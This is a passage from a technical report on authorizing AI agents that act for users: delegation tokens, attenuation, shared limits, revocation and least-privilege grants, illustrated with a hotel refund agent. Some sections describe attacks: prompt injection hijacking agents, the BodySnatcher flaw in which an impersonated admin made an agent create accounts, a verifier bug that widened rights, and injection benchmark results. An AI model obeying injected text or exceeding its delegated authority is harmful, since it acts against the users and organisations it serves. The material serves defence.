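In ordinary OAuth, Dana would approve the connection on a consent screen, and the hotel's identity provider would have no record of it. Here, the hotel decides centrally which applications may connect, and Dana is not asked for consent. The accounting vendor still issues its own token and can refuse the grant or narrow it.

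The grant can state Dana's tenant at the identity provider and, in a separate claim, her tenant at the accounting vendor. It identifies the agent less reliably, because the `act` claim is optional and the draft leaves it to later extensions to define how a provider should process an actor token. The accounting vendor would therefore reliably learn about Dana and the booking application but might never learn that an agent was involved. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) reports that an MCP extension released in June 2026 uses the same grant, so the extension would have the same gap.

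### Two drafts called AAuth, and AIMS

Two unrelated drafts share the name AAuth. The larger one, by Hardt, is a new protocol. Every running agent has its own identifier and signing key and signs each request, so the protocol uses no bearer tokens. An agent can call a service without registering with it first. The user chooses a "person server", which confirms who the agent acts for, obtains the user's consent and keeps a record of what happened.

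The protocol offers services five ways to grant access, and in three of them the service never receives the agent's identifier. Hardt wants this because a service that could identify the agent could favor one vendor's agents, and it wouldn't recognize a user who switched to another agent. Earlier versions of the draft recorded the chain of delegation in an `act` claim, but Hardt removed it because it "served no reader", since a service identifies its immediate caller by its key and can't evaluate the parties further back.

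This is nearly the opposite of the token in Dana's example. Under Hardt's design, the booking service would enforce the limits, and the person server would hold the record connecting the refund to a particular agent. That protects a private individual who deals with many services. It suits the hotel less well, because an investigator at the booking company would need records from the person server to find out which agent issued a wrong refund.

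The other draft, *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), extends OAuth for agents that people reach by phone or text message, where there is no browser for a normal sign-in. The agent asks callers for personal details and uses the answers to obtain a token. Rosenberg and White are mainly concerned that the model might hallucinate and so impersonate someone. If it misheard a caller's date of birth and the result matched another caller, the token would name the wrong person.

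*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which combines existing protocols, including OAuth and the workload identity standards, instead of defining a new one. It treats an agent as a workload like any other. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the paper's first version, from March 2026, called fixed API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and required each agent to have exactly one workload identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name.

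All four are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it carries little weight until a working group adopts it. Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them.

| Proposal | Approach | Status in the IETF tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-App Access (Parecki and colleagues) | Uses a shared identity provider to connect applications | OAuth working group draft; revision 04 of May 21, 2026, with an expiry date of November 22 |
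| AAuth (Hardt) | New protocol in which agents sign every request | Individual draft; revision 11 of September 25, 2026, with an expiry date of March 29, 2027 |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Extends OAuth to phone and text agents | Individual draft, expired; last revision October 19, 2025 |
| AIMS (Kasselman and colleagues) | Guidance on combining existing standards | The workload identity group (WIMSE) adopted it, and by September 9, 2026 its own draft had replaced the original |

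Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Hardt's draft has also become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a use the tracker doesn't show.

### Whether agents need new protocols

The AIMS side thinks most new proposals repeat earlier work. IDPro's *Assembly Required* criticizes them for repeatedly reinventing token formats and even the basic idea of a workload's identity. It describes an "assembly gap", in which the necessary standards exist but companies lack instructions for combining them.

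Hardt replies that agents break OAuth's assumptions. Under OAuth, a developer is supposed to register an application with each service beforehand, but an agent may discover which services it needs only at run time. A client identifier from one service isn't recognized at another, and anyone who steals a bearer token can use it. His main example is MCP, which adopted OAuth and then had to let agents register automatically, with a different identifier at each server.

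MCP's July revision weakens that example because it discourages automatic registration. It favors having an application publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its identifier everywhere. DPoP addresses the complaint about stolen tokens, and Hardt recommends it for existing OAuth systems. Other parts of his case are harder to address with existing mechanisms. For example, when one service calls another on an agent's behalf and the second needs the user's consent, the request for consent must be sent back to the user, and Hardt's protocol defines a route for it.

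Both camps have a commercial interest. Hardt develops his protocol at Hellō, an identity company, while the AIMS drafters include staff of Okta, Ping Identity and Amazon's cloud business, which sell products based on the existing standards. The camps also agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Hardt presents AAuth as a complement to OAuth, and Parecki and Campbell helped write both AIMS and Cross-App Access.

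The dispute hardly matters yet for the booking company. It can already use token exchange, a workload identity and a holder-bound token, which together cover a refund inside its own systems. It would have more reason to wait for the new protocols if it wanted hotels to bring agents of their choice.

### When the account link is wrong

These designs all depend on the `sub` claim identifying the right person. In January 2026, ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organizations, disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-12420, that let an outsider impersonate an employee. AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, named it BodySnatcher.

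ServiceNow lets employees reach its assistants through outside chat tools, so it has to link each chat account to a ServiceNow user. AppOmni found that the connection used the same secret for every customer and that the linking step accepted an email address as proof of identity. Someone with no account who knew an employee's email address could therefore impersonate that employee and direct ServiceNow's AI agents with the employee's rights. The customer's single sign-on and multi-factor checks did not prevent this because the linking step did not require a sign-in. In its demonstration, AppOmni posed as an administrator and got an agent to create a new administrator account.

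On October 30, 2025, before the disclosure, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts. It said it knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

A delegation token would not have helped. Its signature would have been valid and its `act` claim would have identified the right agent. But its `sub` claim would have identified an employee who had asked for nothing, and the log would also have attributed the request to that employee.

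Consent can also be applied to the wrong program. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that relays requests to another company's service may use one fixed client identity there for every program that connects to it. If Dana has approved that identity once, an attacker's program might benefit from her approval. MCP therefore requires such a server to ask for her consent again for each newly registered program.

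The booking company can avoid ServiceNow's mistake by making Dana sign in through the hotel's identity provider when she links her chat account. It should then store the provider's permanent identifier for her and use her email address only to contact her. If Dana leaves and the hotel gives her address to a new clerk, a system that identifies users by email may also give the clerk Dana's rights.

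Cross-App Access lets the receiving service find a user's account by email address or by the service's own identifier for the user. Parecki and colleagues recommend that the grant include at least one of these. The email address is much better evidence than one supplied by an unknown caller, because it arrives in a statement signed by a provider the service already trusts. But matching on the service's own identifier is safer, because the provider's signature can't show whether the address belonged to someone else last month.

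## Keeping the human attached through chains of agents and unattended runs

Suppose the booking company splits the work between two agents. Dana's agent handles bookings and passes refunds to a payments agent, which chooses between the guest's card and bank account and calls a bank tool to send the money. The bank tool doesn't receive the request from Dana directly, so her identity and her limits have to reach it through both agents, either of which may have read text from a stranger.

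### The chain in the token

Token exchange can carry the identity by nesting one `act` claim inside another. The booking agent calls the payments agent with its delegation token for Dana. The payments agent exchanges this for a token that the bank tool will accept, and the authorization server moves the earlier actor down one level:

```json
{
  "iss": "booking-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
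    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" }
  },
  "tenant": "17",
  "aud": "bank-tool",
  "scope": "refunds:issue",
  "exp": 1796464920
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent now using the token, and the most deeply nested one identifies the agent that acted first. Dana remains the subject no matter how many agents are in the chain.

According to the standard by Jones and colleagues, however, a service that applies access rules must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The bank tool can therefore refuse the payments agent, but it can't refuse a request for having passed through the booking agent. If the company wants such a rule, the authorization server can apply it during the exchange, when the booking agent is still the current actor in the token that the payments agent hands in.

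The reliability of the history also depends on the server that wrote it, because that server signs the token as a whole and the standard does not require each agent to sign its own step. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain over successive exchanges. Their draft defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and whether the chain is only declared or also verified.

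Even a fully verified delegation chain would not limit what the agents can do. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, distinguishes recording a chain from attenuating it, which means reducing the authority at each step. The token above covers only refunds, while Dana's agent could also read bookings. The scope was narrowed either because the payments agent asked for less or because the company's server had a policy. The standard suggests scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, but a server could issue the same broad scopes at every hop and still record the chain correctly.

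### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holder can narrow its permissions by adding restrictions, called caveats, to the token itself, without contacting the service that issued it.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work backward from the code to the key. The service that issues the macaroon, here the bank tool, keeps a root key K. It gives the macaroon an identifier and computes a first signature from the two. Each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

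```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "tenant = 17")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 200")
```

The macaroon contains the identifier, the list of caveats and only the latest signature. A holder with s2 can add a caveat by using s2 as the key for s3. To remove the limit of 200 euros, the holder would need s1, which is no longer in the macaroon and can't be calculated from s2. Deleting the caveat from the list doesn't help either, because the bank tool recomputes the whole chain from K and gets a signature that doesn't match.

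If the signature matches, the bank tool tests every caveat against the request, and all of them must hold. Adding `amount <= 500` after `amount <= 200` therefore gains the holder nothing. For Dana's refund, the rights could shrink over three hops:

| Passed from | Passed to | Caveats added | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tool | Booking application | `tenant = 17` | View and refund any payment at Dana's hotel |
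| Booking application | Booking agent | `amount <= 200`, `time < 10:10` | The same until 10:10, with no refund above 200 euros |
| Booking agent | Payments agent | `booking = 4471`, `operation = refund`, `amount <= 180` | Refund up to 180 euros on booking 4471 until 10:10 |

If instructions in a guest's note hijack the booking agent, it might pass on its macaroon without adding the last three caveats. The payments agent then has all of the booking agent's authority, but no more.

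A caveat can also require proof from another service. The application could, for example, require a recent statement from the login service that Dana is still signed in. The holder would have to fetch this statement, itself a small macaroon that may last only seconds, and present it with the original macaroon. In an example by Birgisson and colleagues, a storage service grants Bob access after an authentication service vouches for him, without being told who he is. They count this as a gain in privacy, but it would leave a gap in the booking company's log, so the company would have to add Dana's identity to the macaroon. Macaroons limit the people and programs in a chain without recording who they are, whereas nested `act` claims only record them.

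Macaroons are bearer credentials, so a thief can use a stolen one within its caveats. Only the issuing service can verify them, because verification requires the root key and anyone with that key could also rewrite the caveats. Biscuit, a later design, avoids this restriction by using public-key signatures. A token's creator signs a first block of rights with a secret key, and each later holder can append a block of checks using a throwaway key pair. According to Biscuit's specification, any service with the creator's public key can verify the token, and removing a block invalidates the signature. A holder can also seal the token so that nobody can narrow it further, though a sealed token can still be copied.

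A service can misapply a token's restrictions even when the signature is valid. ArdurAI's *Biscuit Attenuation Narrowing Semantics* (2026), a small project's design record, describes a verifier that processed a token's blocks in order. When an appended block listed permitted tools, the verifier replaced the earlier list with the new one instead of keeping only the tools on both. A holder could therefore widen its own rights by appending a block, without invalidating the signature.

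Few companies seem to use these tokens. An engineer at Fly.io, a hosting company that uses macaroons for its API tokens, wrote in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* that they are "more talked about than implemented". Biscuit is still under development as an open-source project at the Eclipse Foundation, which lists a progress review in July 2026.

### What agent frameworks provide

Developers usually build chains of agents with a framework, a library that runs the model's loop and passes work between agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines whether such frameworks keep a delegated agent within its authority, assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from this. The last column of the table gives their assessment of the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules.

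| Requirement | Meaning | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Chain integrity | Cryptographic evidence traces each agent's authority to a human's grant | Partial |
| Attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| Sender-constrained credentials | A stolen token is useless to another program | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens expire quickly | Yes |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial |
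| Revocation | A withdrawal promptly reaches the code that checks calls | Partial |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to a chain | No |
| Model-independent enforcement | Code outside the model decides what to allow | Partial |

Three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight by default. The evidence differs in strength. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and found that its out-of-scope calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the specification. Their MCP ratings are also inconsistent. In a second table, which compares standards, they give MCP no credit for rotation or revocation and partial credit for audit. In both tables, they rate MCP as doing nothing to narrow authority from one agent to the next.

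The finding means that if a developer connects Dana's agent to a payments agent with default settings, the payments agent has no limits unless the developer adds them. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. When the booking agent delegates to the payments agent, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and usable only by the payments agent's workload identity. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token and logs the chain. Unlike a macaroon's holder, an agent can't narrow its token without the broker, but the company gets a central record of every delegation.

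The broker was compared with a shared bearer credential in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, each in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 combinations with the shared credential and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The size of the gap follows from the design. The scenarios gave each sub-agent a task of one or two actions, and the broker permitted only those. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the reduction depends on the size of the environment. Their more useful point is that an agent's access under the broker stays the same as a company adds tools and records, whereas a shared credential also gives access to everything new.

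The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In a test of its limits, a stolen token worked for an attacker who could also present the victim's workload identity. None of the tests used a live model, and the code isn't public. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles.

Their claim that the broker blocks confused deputies needs a qualification, because an attacker may want something within the agent's task. If Dana's agent is allowed to refund booking 4471 and a guest's note leads it to do so before Dana has decided, the token would still pass the broker's checks.

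### Limits that several agents share

The payments agent's macaroon allows refunds of up to 180 euros, but the bank tool tests that caveat against one request at a time, so two requests for 180 euros would both pass. The same thing can happen when an agent divides its work. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent authorized to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. Attenuation worked at every hop, but it restricts each copy of the authority separately.

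To stay within a total spending limit, the agents need a shared record of what remains. They have to check the balance and deduct from it in one indivisible step, known as atomic reservation. Otherwise, two agents may both read "180 euros left" before either has paid. With atomic reservation, the first agent to ask reserves the 180 euros, and the second finds nothing left.

Retries need similar care because if the bank tool doesn't answer in time, the payments agent can't tell whether the money went out. Payment services commonly have the caller attach an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so that the service recognizes a repeat and doesn't pay again. Zhou and Zhang warn that agents can defeat this method. A conventional program repeats the identical request, while an agent may respond to the timeout with a new plan, such as two refunds of 90 euros or a bank transfer instead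 of a card refund, and the new requests no longer carry the old identifier. It is safer for the company's code to keep the 180 euros reserved under Dana's task until the bank tool reports what happened, whatever the model tries next.

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* builds shared limits into delegation. Each agent's scope specifies which resources, types of action and classes of data are permitted, and which combinations of actions are forbidden. When one agent delegates to another, infrastructure outside the model calculates the new scope. The new scope permits only what both the delegating agent's scope and the new agent's role allow, and it forbids every combination of actions that either of them forbids.

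A budget accompanies the scope, with six ceilings:

- the number of delegations in the chain
- the total damage the actions could do
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- the crossing of domains
- the computing cost

Agents in a chain share one limit on damage, so a new agent gets only what earlier agents have left. If the limit is 1.0 and earlier agents have used 0.7, the next agent has at most 0.3, and the system deducts from that amount before an action runs. In one of Muruaga's tests, the system blocked a third transfer when the limit allowed two. Muruaga also proves that, in a single line of delegation, no agent can reach more than the agent that delegated to it. Two payments agents working side by side stay within a common limit only if both draw on the same session record and the system admits their actions one at a time.

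The system can also forbid combinations of actions within a session, because an agent that may read confidential files and may send outside email can leak the files without breaking either rule. Muruaga tested the system on simulated workplace tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. Attacks that send data out had succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the domain, but none succeeded with the system in place. The success rate of attacks that manipulate records fell from 90.5 to 12.1 percent.

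These results depend on a complete list of combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the system stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks, but 39.9 percent succeeded once Muruaga removed a single pair from the list. Attacks that do direct harm still succeeded 60.4 percent of the time because they needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take. Paying a guest who is owed nothing is an attack of that kind. The protection also lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approvals, and by 13.9 points when it denied every action that needed approval. The record of past actions covers only one session, so the system does not stop an agent that reads a file in one session and sends it in the next.

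### When no single user is present

Dana may not be at her desk when the agent acts. She might tell it to refund the deposits for cancelled bookings every Monday at six in the morning. She is still the initiator, because her standing instruction causes each run, but her token expired half an hour after she last signed in. A front desk may also share one agent in a chat channel, where a clerk asks for a refund, a colleague corrects the amount and a trainee writes "go ahead". Dana may also stop working at the hotel while the Monday refunds keep running.

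A company can give the agent authority of its own, store Dana's permission for later use, or ask someone to approve each run. This choice determines who can be identified in the log.

| Arrangement | What the log can show | If Dana leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own identity, with a named owner | The agent acted, and a certain employee is responsible for it | The hotel names a new owner |
| Stored grant | The agent acted for Dana under an instruction she gave earlier | The job stops until someone else authorizes it |
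| Fresh approval | The agent proposed the refund and a certain person approved it | Another authorized clerk can approve |

**The agent's own identity.** *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains why shared agents often share a credential. Companies create agents for each channel, code repository or automated pipeline, but the person who creates an agent usually has no right to issue credentials at the services it will use. Every agent therefore gets the same credential, and the services can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

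Under Carleton's proposal, the platform that hosts the agents signs a short statement naming one agent. An administrator configures the hotel's accounting service once to trust the platform, and the service's authorization server then accepts agents it has never seen before. The statement contains a permanent identifier that the platform never reuses, along with details such as the agent's groups, roles and channel. The service decides what the agent may do based on those details. A platform with many customers must use a separate issuer for each, so the signature shows which customer the agent belongs to.

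The proposal covers only agents that act on their own behalf, not access for users. The log would show that the front desk's agent made a refund but not which clerk in the channel asked for it. Naming an owner wouldn't identify the clerk, since the owner is responsible for the agent but didn't ask for this refund. The company would also have to keep the list of owners itself, because the August version doesn't include an owner in its standard details.

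By the November 2, 2026 revision, Campbell (2026) of Ping Identity and staff of OpenAI, Okta and Defakto Security had joined Carleton of Anthropic in writing the draft. It remains an individual draft and is presented as exploratory. It still excludes users but is meant to work alongside delegation, with the agent as the actor.

That combination would suit the front desk. The agent could use its own identity to watch for cancelled bookings, but for a refund it would need a token for the clerk who asked. If it used its own rights for refunds, the trainee could get one by asking in the channel. The application would have to choose whose token to use, because it has a record of which account posted each message. If the model chose, it might attribute the trainee's "go ahead" to the colleague.

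Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) take a stricter view in *Overlaying Governance*, where agents have their own identities but may work only under a user's delegation. There would then always be a person to name. This rule fits Dana's Monday job but not the nightly invoice checker, which doesn't work for any single clerk and still needs its own narrowly scoped account.

The company can record Dana's instruction as a stored grant, with its limits and an end date, and issue a new short-lived token for each run. The log then lists Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. It should also record that the authority came from a standing instruction. Otherwise, an investigator might conclude that Dana personally issued the refunds at six in the morning.

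A grant can outlast the rights behind it. If the hotel takes away Dana's refund rights on Friday, Monday's job should fail, so the server has to compare the grant with her current rights at every run. A token issued in advance can't by itself reflect later changes to those rights. Ibrahim and Li object to nested tokens partly because their contents are fixed, and propose treating delegation as a contract whose conditions the system tests when the agent acts. If Dana leaves, the job should stop unless a colleague authorizes it in their own name. Otherwise the log would attribute refunds to someone who no longer works there.

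**Fresh approval.** The agent can prepare the refunds at six and wait for a clerk to approve them at eight. This ties each refund to a person who saw it, which a grant from months ago can't do. The approval should apply only to what the clerk saw. In Muruaga's system, an approval works once, expires and contains a fingerprint of the action, its target and its arguments, so nobody can reuse an approval for 180 euros on booking 4471 for a different booking. IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), another draft, combines separate proposals for requesting a user's consent while a grant is in progress and for keeping the confirmation as evidence.

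Requiring approval means the job no longer runs unattended, and a clerk with sixty refunds to approve may stop reading them. For Dana's Monday job, the hotel could use a stored grant for deposits below a certain sum and ask for approval above it. If another clerk approves, the log should record both names, because Dana gave the instruction and her colleague allowed the payment.

### Withdrawing authority from a chain

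Suppose Dana's manager cancels her refund rights at 10:03, while the agents are working. Both agents already hold tokens, which stay valid until they expire unless something revokes them.

Birgisson and colleagues list four ways to revoke such credentials. The issuer can make them expire very quickly, require recent proof that they are still valid, check them against a central record, or split the authority so that the holder must collect a fresh part before each use. Offline narrowing makes the central record harder to keep, because the bank tool has no record of a copy until someone presents it. Biscuit's documentation likewise leaves revocation to an outside system.

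Revoking access along a chain is easier when one broker issues every token. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker links each token to the one it came from, so revoking the booking agent's token also invalidates the payments agent's. But a real company's chains will often branch and meet again. If the payments agent also works for a clerk called Omar, canceling Dana's grant shouldn't stop Omar's refunds. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that treats delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent path to it remains valid. The company would still have to check that the payments agent uses the remaining access only for Omar's tasks.

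The Workload Authorization Grant relies on expiry to cut off a retired agent. The platform stops signing statements for the agent, but statements and access tokens already issued remain valid until they expire. In Carleton's example, a statement lasts five minutes, so if access tokens last ten, a retired agent could continue for up to fifteen minutes. There is not yet a signal to tell the other service that the agent has been retired.

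None of these methods cancels a request the bank tool has already received. If the payments agent sent the refund at 10:02, only the bank tool or the bank behind it can stop the payment, and only if one of them offers a way to do so. Revocation also cannot retrieve information an agent has already passed to someone else.

A request that timed out is the most awkward case. Revoking the grant stops the payments agent from trying again, but Dana's manager still doesn't know whether the guest has the money. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorization behind it until the service confirms what happened. The company must therefore keep a record of Dana's grant after revoking it, because it may need the grant to explain a payment that shows up the next day.

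## Cutting permissions down to the user, the agent and the task

Dana, her manager and a trainee may all use the same agent, but they don't have the same permissions. So for each request, the system has to work out what the agent may do for that person on that task.

### The intersection rule

The safe choice is to give the agent only the permissions found in all three of these sets: what the user may do, what the agent may do for any user, and what the task grant allows.

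```
effective authority = user ∩ agent ∩ task grant
```

Suppose all three people ask the agent to refund 180 euros on booking 4471, and the application drafts the same task grant each time. The trainee, an intern, may only look at bookings.

| Who asks | The person may | The agent may | The task grant allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Read and change bookings, refund | Read bookings, refund, message guests | Read bookings, refund | Read bookings, refund |
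| Manager | Read and change bookings, refund, set room prices | Same | Same | Read bookings, refund |
| Trainee | Read bookings | Same | Same | Read bookings |

The agent never gets the manager's right to set room prices. The trainee's agent can look up the booking but can't pay anyone. When the user, the agent and the task have different limits for the same permission, the lowest one applies. If clerks may refund up to 500 euros, agents up to 200 and this task up to 180, the agent may refund up to 180 on this task.

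A system that accepts a call when either the user or the agent has the right to make it grants the union of their permissions instead. The trainee could then issue refunds and message guests, because the agent can do both. A system that uses a service account, such as the one for invoicing, ignores the user's permissions altogether.

A task grant is supposed to stay within the user's authority, but it could contain a mistake, or the hotel could take away Dana's refund rights after the application drafts it. OpenFGA's *task based authorization*, part of the documentation for an open-source authorization system, therefore calls for two checks, one on the user's access to the resource and one on the task's permission to act. The framework by Ibrahim and Li similarly adds delegation checks on top of a company's existing access rules, so the company doesn't have to rewrite those rules for agents.

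### Okta's salary test

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) shows what can happen when a system leaves the user's rights out of access decisions. Okta built a test server with salary data and three scopes: reading one's own pay, reading everyone's pay and changing anyone's pay. Charlie, an engineer, could read only his own. Alice, who plans compensation, could read everyone's. Bob, the finance chief, could read and change everyone's.

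Okta modeled the same assistant agent in two ways and had it request progressively broader tokens for Alice, Bob and Charlie. When the agent was modeled as a service app, it obtained its tokens through token exchange and received every scope it requested. Charlie's agent could read the chief executive's salary and change anyone's pay, and Alice's agent could change pay too. When the agent had its own identity and used Cross-App Access, its requests were refused whenever they exceeded the person's rights. Bob already had all three of the rights requested, so his agent received the same scopes either way.

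The server refused a whole request if any part of it was not allowed. When Charlie's agent asked for access to both his own salary and everyone's, the server issued no token, rather than one limited to his own salary. The agent would have had to ask again for less.

Okta sells the version that did better and helped write Cross-App Access. It attributes the difference to the identity model alone, although the two versions also used different protocols. The token exchange standard lets each authorization server decide which scopes to grant, so a server that checked the request against Charlie's rights could also have refused the service app. The test does show that naming the user in a token is not enough to limit an agent's access, because the service app's token named Charlie as its subject and still gave his agent access to the whole payroll.

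Okta's version of the rule combines the rights of the user and the agent with what the server offers, but leaves out the task. If Bob asked only to see a salary, his agent could still get a token for changing it, which a task grant would prevent.

### Putting the amount and the booking in the token

An ordinary scope such as `refunds:issue` can't express such a grant, because it names only a kind of action. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". OAuth scopes authorize operators, although people usually ask for operations.

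*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), a proposed internet standard, adds a field called `authorization_details` for this purpose. It contains a list of objects, each with a `type` that determines which other fields may appear. The standard suggests some common fields, including `actions` for what the caller may do and `identifier` for a particular resource, and each service can define more. With this field in place of the scopes, the token for Dana's refund might look like this:

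```json
{
  "iss": "booking-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" },
  "tenant": "17",
  "aud": "booking-service",
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "booking_refund",
      "actions": ["read", "refund"],
      "identifier": "4471",
      "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "180.00" },
      "max_refunds": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

The agent may now read booking 4471 and refund it once, up to 180 euros, until 10:10. The booking company would define `max_amount` and `max_refunds` itself. The booking service would also have to count the refunds it has made.

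An object permits every combination of the actions and data types it lists. If it lists the actions "read" and "change" and the data types "bookings" and "invoices", the agent can read and change both. If the agent should read invoices but change only bookings, the application has to request two objects. The authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognize, so a misspelled limit produces an error instead of a token without the limit.

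The server can also fill in details that the application leaves out. In one example from the standard, an application requests read access to a medical record without having its number. The user picks the record while approving the request, and the server adds the number to the grant.

The intersection rule is harder to apply to these objects than to plain scopes. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to tell whether one grant is broader than another, because each service defines its own fields. For example, "write" may include the right to read in one service but not in another. The booking company would need its own code to compare two refund grants.

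An agent dealing with an unfamiliar service also needs to know how to describe each type of request. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard gives applications no way to look this up. The draft proposes descriptions that software can retrieve and a standard error for requests with too little detail.

Limits can also be lost when one system passes a request to another. Suppose the booking company records Dana's limit of 180 euros, but its payment provider accepts only a general "refund" scope. The provider could validate the token correctly and still pay 1,800 euros. Zhou and Zhang state that, after such a translation, the credentials and checks must in practice allow only what the user's approved policy allows. If the provider can't check the amount, the booking company has to do so before sending the request.

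The token above doesn't limit how much data the agent gets back. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats that as a separate level of least privilege. For example, looking up booking 4471 might return the guest's home address, which the refund doesn't require, so the lookup function could leave it out.

### Writing grants by hand

A person or a system has to produce a grant for each request. Four methods of doing this differ in what they start from and how precise the grant can be.

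| Method | Starts from | What sets the limits | Finest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Knowledge of the tools and usual tasks | A developer or administrator | Anything the system can check |
| Computed from a plan | The agent's planned calls | An optimization program | A scope |
| Drafted by a model | The user's request and the tool list | A model, with rules that check later changes | The value of an argument |
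| Matched by meaning | The user's request and the scopes the agent asks for | A model | A scope |

Refunds are routine, so a developer at the booking company could write one template for them. For each request, code would fill in the clerk, tenant, booking and amount. This works less well for an agent that handles hundreds of different tasks, because someone would have to write a template for each.

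In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested hand-written rules on ASB, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks in ten agent scenarios, and no attack succeeded. They also found that some of ASB's attack tools looked so much like legitimate ones that even a person would have to know in advance which to trust. A company may not know that about every tool it adds.

People also make mistakes when they write rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which independently assesses Progent, considers hand-written policies error-prone even with tools that check them. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that every enforcement mechanism it covers assumes an honest policy author and none deals with mistakes in the policy itself.

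A company can also combine hand-written limits with automatic ones. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a fixed maximum set of permissions for each role, a classifier that selects permissions for the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations. If the classifier made a mistake on Dana's request, the maximum for clerks would still apply.

### Computing a grant from the agent's plan

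*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which scopes a plan needs. It first uses each service's public documentation to list the functions each scope permits. One scope ranks above another in a hierarchy if it permits everything the other does and more.

When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then solves an optimization problem, in which a scope's cost is the number of functions it permits:

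```
minimize     the total cost of the chosen scopes
subject to   at least one chosen scope permits each planned call
```

Dana's plan has two calls, `get_booking` and `issue_refund`. Suppose `bookings:read` permits four functions, `refunds:issue` permits two, and `bookings:manage` permits twenty, including both calls. The two narrow scopes permit six functions in total, compared with twenty for the broad one, so MiniScope chooses the narrow ones. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 functions are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total.

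If the user hasn't already granted the chosen scopes, MiniScope prompts the user to do so. The user can refuse, or allow them once, for the session or always. The agent receives only a session token, and MiniScope adds the user's real credential to calls that fall within the granted scopes.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, using requests generated by a language model. For comparison, they asked five models to choose the scopes for each plan. Three commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the minimal set 70 to 83 percent of the time, and two open models (Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B) found it 20 to 34 percent of the time. In requests that spanned several applications, Qwen3's choices permitted, on average, more than twice as many functions as MiniScope's. The comparison treated MiniScope's own answers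 as correct, so no model could outscore it, and all five models are now at least a year old. MiniScope's calculation added 1 to 6 percent to the running time.

They also applied the method to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its permissions covered 50 functions, including some for changing and deleting email. They calculated that 32 functions were enough.

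Which permissions MiniScope treats as minimal depends on its cost model. The model in the paper gives the same weight to a function that deletes a booking as to one that displays it, although developers can supply another model. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best solution is unique. One scope might permit refunds and room changes, and another refunds and access to invoices. If both permit the same number of functions, the count gives no reason to prefer either, though the hotel might strongly prefer one.

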